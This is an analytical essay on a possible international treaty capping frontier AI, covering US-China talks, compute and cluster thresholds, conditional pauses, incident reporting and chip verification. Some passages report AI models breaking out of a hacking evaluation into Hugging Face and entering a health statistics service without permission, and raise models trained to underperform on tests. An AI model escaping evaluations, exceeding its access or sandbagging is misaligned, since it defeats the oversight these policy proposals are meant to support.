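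The weapons talks have a fallback that frontier AI lacks. In 2021, campaigners proposed that willing states agree among themselves and then put pressure on the others, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join the 1997 mine ban, but most of the world did, and the treaty helped make mines disreputable. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China might establish a similar norm, but it would cover almost none of the development it was meant to control.

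Objectors in Geneva could also point to the laws of war, which already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. No comparable body of law covers the training of a frontier model, so states have one fewer excuse for refusing new rules, but negotiators also have much less to build on.

### What governments want

The US government is openly hostile to global rules. In September Trump posted that the only guardrails AI needs are a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. (His administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) In the same remarks he called the technology "almost completely good" but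 said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, has a more specific agenda. In a speech on 10 November, reported in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. His agenda is compatible with Trump's position because exchanging test methods does not limit what American companies build.

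Chinese officials are much more receptive to rules. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, had proposed in October that they discuss globally applicable rules and standards (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesman said China also wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

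None of this is an offer to slow down. Wang spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, and Trump asserted before the September summit that China, too, wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, endorsing "human control" commits China to very little until someone defines it, and a UN process would give Beijing a forum in which many states share its complaints about American dominance. China's support for global rules may be sincere, but nobody has tested it by proposing a draft treaty that would stop a Chinese training run.

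Britain has made the most concrete proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a Manchester Compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
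- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reporting and independent checks could become treaty duties without much redrafting. The other two guardrails describe outcomes, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of them for much more capable models. The list contains no limit on training, which probably makes it easier to sign, and Burnham hopes leaders will do so at a summit in November 2027. But the G20 also works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, and other governments' reactions may be an early sign of how much of the Compact they would accept.

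The European Union is the major power most comfortable with binding rules, having passed the AI Act and ratified the Council of Europe's convention. But EU law leaves national security to the member states, so the EU and all 27 members would probably have to ratify a treaty that opened sensitive data centres to foreign inspectors. Leicht also notes that American pressure has had some success in obstructing the AI Act. Washington might therefore see a European treaty proposal as another attempt to regulate American companies.

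Most states have no frontier developer. AI and any treaty on it would affect them, but they have little say in either. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports an interview with Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026. Asked how the UN could offer the Global South more than a performative seat at the table, she replied that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible".

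Many of these states are more concerned about access than about caps. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are still offline, and at the summit the UN launched a commission to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. To a country whose schools and hospitals cannot yet use AI, a treaty that restricts chips could look like a way for rich states to protect their lead. Its government might reasonably ask for computing power or access to models in exchange for joining.

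### What the United States and China have agreed

The current talks between the United States and China began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The one precedent was a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

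The dialogue's first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel, with another exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

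Bessent presented the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November as a way to advance the dialogue. The understanding about human involvement in major military decisions became public the next day, when he described it on television. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not any limit on military systems. It is also unclear how much a human would have to do, since a general who approves a whole campaign and an officer who approves each strike are both "involved".

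Nothing public in this sequence appears to be legally binding. The military understanding is not a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines one, because it is not in writing. Spoken agreements can still bind states under older rules of international law, but only if the states intend to create a legal duty, and neither government has indicated that it did. The incident channel is described in writing, but each side issued its own description. Even informal documents can be binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because they recorded commitments that the two states had accepted. The two announcements about the incident channel describe a plan for officials to talk, which falls well short of such commitments.

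The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the two governments would urgently need a way to establish that the break-in was not an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that Trump is willing to talk because he is confident of America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, Trump's willingness could shrink as China catches up. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

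### Does the United States need anyone else?

Leicht argues that the United States is reluctant because it needs little from other countries on AI governance. State or federal law would be enough to change how American companies build or release models. Washington wants other things from its allies, including military bases, intelligence and help with export controls, but it does not particularly want them to regulate AI. Less powerful countries therefore have little to offer. Leicht adds that their governments know less about AI than the two governments they hope to constrain, and that their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

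This argument is persuasive for most everyday regulation, but less so for risks from abroad, because Congress cannot make a Chinese developer test its models or stop a training run in Shenzhen. Export controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot make them take safety precautions. Bessent himself has said that talks with China could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reports. American officials currently seem to worry more about losing to a Chinese laboratory than about an accident in one. If they came to fear both equally, they would need China's consent.

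Leicht probably also underestimates the less powerful countries, some of which have gained an advantage in expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. That expertise might get Britain a hearing, but it doesn't give Britain leverage. The Netherlands has leverage because of ASML, though using it against the United States would risk a close security relationship.

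Leicht concludes that governments should prepare narrow agreements for moments when their interests suddenly align. In 1922, Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit their battleships once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the Americans had little need for more ships. The argument is sensible for harms that governments can see and survive, but it works badly for a model that nobody can recall or control after release, because an agreement reached then would come too late.

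### A small core or the whole world

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with the two indispensable states, the United States and China. They would form an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected violations and appoints the head of a technical body. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body can make urgent changes to the treaty's limits alone, but these lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Other states join as ordinary parties. The council can invite some of them to its discussions, and powerful ones could bargain for permanent seats.

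This design is attractive because AI changes quickly, and two governments can update a rule faster than 193 can. The existing limits also stay in place when the members disagree, which reduces the harm from deadlock. But if better training methods made those limits too loose, either member could permanently block the council from tightening them.

Other states would have many reasons to resent the draft treaty. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every training run above a certain size, so a French or Indian company would need permission from two foreign governments, both home to its competitors. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could face sanctions or efforts to disrupt their projects. International law voids a treaty that a state accepts under the threat or use of force, but it has no such settled rule for economic pressure.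 Consent given under economic pressure could therefore be legally valid, but the governments that gave it might still look for a way out.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for such a design. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the final treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest agreed not to acquire them. It now has 191 parties, and most experts credit it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. But France and China did not join until 1992, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty against superintelligence would have to do better, because in their view a single exception could be fatal.

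A universal UN process would be fairer, and a modest version has already begun. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, first met in Geneva in July 2026. A 40-member scientific panel assesses the evidence alongside it. Just before that summer's meetings, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. A shared assessment could make consent easier, since governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about what is worth giving up to avoid it. Broad participation also matters because the next important data-centre host could be a country that nobody would now invite to a small meeting.

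The UN process is a much weaker way to make binding rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told the July summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reports. The American and Chinese governments were absent from the commission the UN launched there. China has instead been active in technical standards groups, where a state-backed Chinese academy leads work on a system for evaluating models. Standards can shape what companies build, but a developer can usually ignore one unless a government or a customer requires it.

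UN members could avoid a deadlock by voting, as they did in 2017, when 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. When the ban entered into force in 2021, no nuclear-armed state had joined. It has not removed any weapons, though it may stigmatise them, as its supporters argue. An AI treaty adopted over American and Chinese objections would likewise not bind either country.

The small core is therefore the more promising route to a cap on training, since a universal treaty would need the same two consents plus many others. The core would be stronger if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea from the start, because they could do real damage by staying out, and if it offered other states access to AI and a fair hearing. Scher and colleagues would build up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures similar to the US-China incident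 channel. They also concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the US government still isn't.

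## Disagreement over thresholds: what exactly would be limited

Even if both governments became worried enough to accept a limit, their negotiators would still have to agree on what it applied to. A treaty that banned "dangerous" models without defining them would leave each government to decide whether its own companies had broken it. Arms-control treaties often avoid this problem by setting a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 naval treaty, which limited warships by displacement.

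A good threshold would cover the AI models that could do serious harm and exempt the rest. Rival governments would be able to check whether a model crosses it, preferably before the model is built, and developers would find it hard to game. It would also have to last, because renegotiating a treaty takes years. Every kind of threshold proposed so far does badly on at least one of these criteria.

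### Counting training compute

Most proposals use training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data,

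C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a "systemic risk" category, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban some models below that threshold.

| Threshold | Text | What applies above it | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training | Above |
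| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Ban | Above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties for "systemic risk" | Below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Reporting to the US government | Below |

The other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues describe their own thresholds as guesses. They deliberately set them low because a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Their draft would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and of 50 to 100 other models that existed by then. It would let people keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall published weights, but would limit any further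 training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

Compute has the advantage that developers and inspectors can estimate it before training starts, but they have to agree on what to count. Researchers disagree about whether to include only the main training run or also later refinement and the computing used to run the finished model. The number format also matters, because chips can do more operations per second at lower precision. The draft closes that loophole by counting either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

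A loophole that is harder to close is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. The draft might prevent this with its list of approved training methods, which anyone training above 10²² FLOP would have to follow.

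### Testing capability and judging risk

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability limit therefore applies only once a model exists, and by then it may be too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. Training spreads copies across many chips, and the weights of the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Testing can also go wrong, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face.

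Test results are also hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help. Such a trial would be persuasive, but probably slow compared with the pace of new models. Treating a failed test as a sign of safety also assumes that the test showed the model's full ability, and a developer facing a ban would have a reason to train its model to do badly.

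Another option is to limit assessed risk, which also takes account of safeguards and security. A very capable model in a secure laboratory may be less risky than a weaker one that anybody can download. Nuclear regulators already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal for new reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Engineers can estimate this chance from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but AI has no comparable record.

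A risk limit would also raise disagreements about which risks matter most. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese policymakers worry less than American AI leaders about human extinction and more about political and social harms, including deepfakes of leaders and chatbots that encourage psychological dependence. An American and a Chinese assessor could therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its risk was acceptable.

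### Limiting the size of a cluster

A treaty could instead regulate hardware by requiring monitoring of any chip cluster (a group of chips that can work together on one job) above a certain size. Scher and colleagues set this threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

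The cluster limit is meant to support the compute limit. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 of them could train the 70-billion-parameter model above in about a week. Anyone planning a banned training run would therefore need either many chips, which are hard to hide, or a long time.

Cluster size is a poor measure of danger on its own, because the same chips can forecast the weather. Developers could also try to stay under the limit by splitting up a cluster. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them or work on the same job. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips but might struggle to find those below 100, so their limit would be difficult to enforce.

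| Threshold | Tracks danger? | Measurable? | Hard to game? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes, before training | Partly | No |
| Capability tests | Well, if the tests are good | Only once a model exists, and unreliably | No | Fairly well |
| Assessed risk | Best in principle | Barely | No, since assessors can shade their judgement | Yes |
| Cluster size | Weakly | Yes, for large clusters | Partly | No |

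Better drafting alone won't settle the argument over thresholds, mainly because the thresholds that governments can measure well go out of date and the ones that would stay relevant are hard to measure.

### How a fixed limit decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep blocking the same capability, a treaty would have to lower its limit at the same rate. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would become:

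- at 3 times a year, 10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP
- at 60 times a year, 10²⁴ ÷ 60³ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do the first amount of training in about a month. A single H100 could do the second in about 80 minutes, so controlling chips would be close to useless in that case.

The high rate probably couldn't last for three years, though. If developers follow a common rule of thumb and use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula implies a model of about 90 billion parameters for 10²⁴ FLOP and one of about 200 million for 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The small model is very unlikely to be able to do everything the large one can. But even one year at the high rate would be a problem, because it would lower the limit to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

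Even at the low rate, the treaty would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three to ensure that dangerous training on an unmonitored cluster still took two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete with very little warning.

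For this reason their draft also restricts research into more efficient AI, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind is necessary for restraint to last more than a few months. It would work less well if AI systems took over the research, which AI companies are trying hard to achieve.

Inference scaling weakens the compute limit in a different way. Letting a finished model run for longer on a problem, which uses more inference, can make it more capable, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. If dangerous results need a huge amount of inference, the work will mostly happen on large clusters that inspectors already watch. If they don't, inspectors would have to watch small clusters too, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a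 few to run.

Developers could get around the cluster limit through distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small clusters that are each legal. Governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They could also limit memory, because large models need a lot of it. An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defined the permitted cluster by computing power alone. The later version adds a memory limit to make distributed training harder.

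### What governments could not get back

Barnett, who also helped write that later version, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and spread without human help |
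| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the reversible developments are political. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them later, but researchers can't unlearn a cheaper way to train a model. If Barnett is right, the lack of political will that blocks a treaty today is easier to reverse than the technical changes that happen in the meantime.

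These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The influence of AI companies, for example, could be very hard to reverse once a country's economy and army depended on their products. Barnett also accepts that nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are. He therefore recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated. If these really are cheap, they are sensible even for a government that doubts it will ever want a cap.

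### Who is caught and who is exempt

The threshold also determines which developers the treaty would burden. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect only very rich developers, but a limit of 10²¹ would affect many university groups, because 16 H100s can reach it in less than a day. Scher and colleagues' draft would benefit companies that trained large models before the treaty, since they could keep selling those models while new companies could not train their own.

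The United States and China would have similar reasons to disagree. A common cap on compute would cancel much of America's advantage in chips, because American companies could no longer use their extra chips to train bigger models. China has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

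Chinese suspicion goes beyond the choice of number. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, sees a parallel with nuclear weapons and thinks China is trying to match the American arsenal before it negotiates so that it won't bargain from a weaker position. A threshold well above today's frontier would give China more room to catch up but do less to reduce the danger.

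Exemptions create further disputes. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. This would spare useful products but give companies a reason to present their general-purpose models as medical ones.

Governments would also have to agree on who may change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for governments to review it at least once a year and another for a review every couple of months. At the highest estimated rate of progress, a limit would be too loose by a factor of 60 after a year and by a factor of about two after two months. Dozens of governments can't renegotiate a treaty every two months, so frequent revision would mean handing the decision to a small body.

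The two versions of the MIRI draft give that power to different bodies. The earlier one lets a 15-member council change the limits by majority vote. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If only ten members attended, six votes would be enough to lower the amount of compute American companies could use. It is hard to imagine the US Senate agreeing to that. Under the later version, the United States and China decide on changes and each has a veto, an arrangement both would find much easier to accept.

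Military systems are probably the hardest exemption to settle. The EU's AI Act leaves them out. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty should ideally include them, and the training ban in Scher and colleagues' draft covers governments as well as companies. If a treaty exempted armed forces, a government could move its largest training run to a military laboratory. But other states would want to check secret data centres under a treaty that included them, and Barnett expects some governments to refuse.

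The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions concerns how armies use AI, not what they may build, so it does not settle the disagreement over thresholds. It also does not clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define those decisions, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

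### Duties that begin with a trigger

A conditional treaty avoids some of these arguments by postponing the burdensome obligations. States agree now on what they will do if a specified event happens. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for roughly this kind of pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Scholefield and colleagues offer a more detailed, two-step version. Training above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would then test the model at intervals during development, and if they found that it posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The threshold would only determine which models are examined, so the treaty would not depend on it to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

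The attraction is that governments can sign without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Chan reports that Chinese AI companies, and apparently Chinese policymakers, think AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down today, but it might accept a duty to pause later because it expects never to have to pause.

The trigger is weak because the government that must order the pause will often be the one whose company has just pulled ahead, and it will be under enormous pressure to find the risk acceptable. Its testing institute may not be strong enough to resist that pressure. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American testing body has an annual budget of only $15 million and that China has no central equivalent. The trigger can also come too late, because copies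 of the model may already be elsewhere by the time testers find a dangerous ability.

A conditional treaty would therefore be more credible if other states could check for themselves whether the trigger had been met, or if foreign testers took part in that decision. It would also need to trigger well before the abilities that worry everyone appear. Both changes would weaken the treaty's main attraction, which was that signing it required little of states.

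### What counts as an incident

The incident channel between the United States and China shows how hard it is to define even a very light duty. In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described it as a channel for handling "AI-related incidents". The Straits Times reported that the American proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security, and that by November Bessent was speaking of "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that on 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, there was still no public definition of a reportable incident.

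The definition of an incident can determine whether one government must notify the other. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Paul Triolo's suggested trigger, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, would have required Washington to call Beijing. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that definition, Washington would not have to report such an intrusion.

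Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful for deciding how to respond, but it would be a poor condition for making the call, because the two governments may disagree about which kind of incident they face. Kimmel says a similar problem undermined a 2015 agreement between the United States and China against stealing trade secrets online. The agreement covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

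A definition based on observable facts would work better. For example, each government could promise to call the other whenever an AI system from its territory enters the other country's computers without permission, whatever the reason. This would produce some unnecessary calls and embarrassment, but a false alarm is much less dangerous than an accident that looks like an attack.

Even with a good definition, the channel might not work. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so officials might not know they had anything to report. The other side might also not answer. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon above the United States, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

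### Why an imperfect limit can still be worth having

Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds an imperfect but necessary tool, and arms control offers some support for that view. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect, but it still committed its parties to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

An imperfect limit can also gain time. At the low estimate of algorithmic progress, a limit ten times lower delays a given capability by about two years. At the high estimate, the delay is only about seven months, though even that could matter if safety researchers used it well.

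Parties to a treaty can also adjust its numerical limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. An AI treaty could go further and lower its compute limit automatically each year unless the parties agreed to stop, so a veto could not keep an outdated limit in place. However, the limit might keep falling after progress had slowed and start to restrict harmless models.

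How accurate a threshold must be depends on what it triggers. If it triggers an audit or a report, a poorly set threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork and misses some models, and governments can correct it as they learn. A permanent ban on superintelligence has far less room for error, because one sufficiently dangerous model below the threshold could defeat its purpose.

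## Verification: what states would have to reveal to each other

Governments that agreed on a threshold would still need to check whether the others were keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

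Enforcement is what states do about a violation once they know of it. Under the nuclear treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors and reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, but mostly leaves the response to states. Verification and enforcement can overlap. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chip built to refuse banned work, which would both check compliance and enforce it. They also suggest that a treaty could count refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

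### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but the inspectors would then learn too much. A visit that shows a military base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete without it.

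In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Suppose that

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- *k* is the cost of the attempt
- *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than if it is caught and punished
- *S* is what the two states save between them by having a deal, all of which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance

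Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If λ doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, it has to catch at least seven in eight.

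τ also has an upper limit, because the more the inspectors see, the more the watching state could gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If the inspected state is safe only while τ stays below 0.6, a deal can limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this upper limit, some level of monitoring short of certainty would always be enough for a deal.

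Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the programmes also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, and the two countries went to war in 2003. Iraq's plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended complicates the case slightly, because it meant only permanent inspections would have settled the matter.

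The 1922 naval treaty did not need inspectors because spies and reporters could see battleships under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and Britain refused to admit any. British stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviet Union. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 had narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections to inspections were mostly about hiding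 waste and incompetence. The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, which makes it easier to judge in hindsight than to predict.

### The same chips for everyone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They compared 24 of them on how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely if the two versions look alike, and a close look exposes many other things if the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and military drones, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it too.

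Their forecast is about limits on *military* AI. A cap on training compute would apply to everyone, so inspectors would need to know only how much computing went into a model, not whether it was meant for a bank or an air force. But the second problem remains in full, because one data centre can hold a company's next model, its customers' files and work for an intelligence agency.

To verify a cap, inspectors would have to establish that the data centres they know about are following the rules and that they know about all the important ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme is only about as good as its weakest part, so even perfect monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a state can easily keep another site secret.

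### Tracking chips

The first step is to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and follow it through packaging and delivery to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort.

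Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this estimate, think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Even a tiny fraction of those would be enough for a large training run.

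Scher and Thiergart rated a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. The registry would show how much computing power each company and government has, which armed forces in particular may not want to disclose. It would not show what the chips are being used for.

Chips could also report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world and timing the replies. This would reveal only a general location and require no visits, but each chip would need a secret key that even a government could not extract. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. A tamper-proof processor that could be added to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Both timelines would start only once the work was funded.

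### Declarations and inspections

Each state would declare its AI data centres and the chips in them, and foreign inspectors would visit to check that the chips were there. The inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a site's declared chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras could show whether chips left the building between visits.

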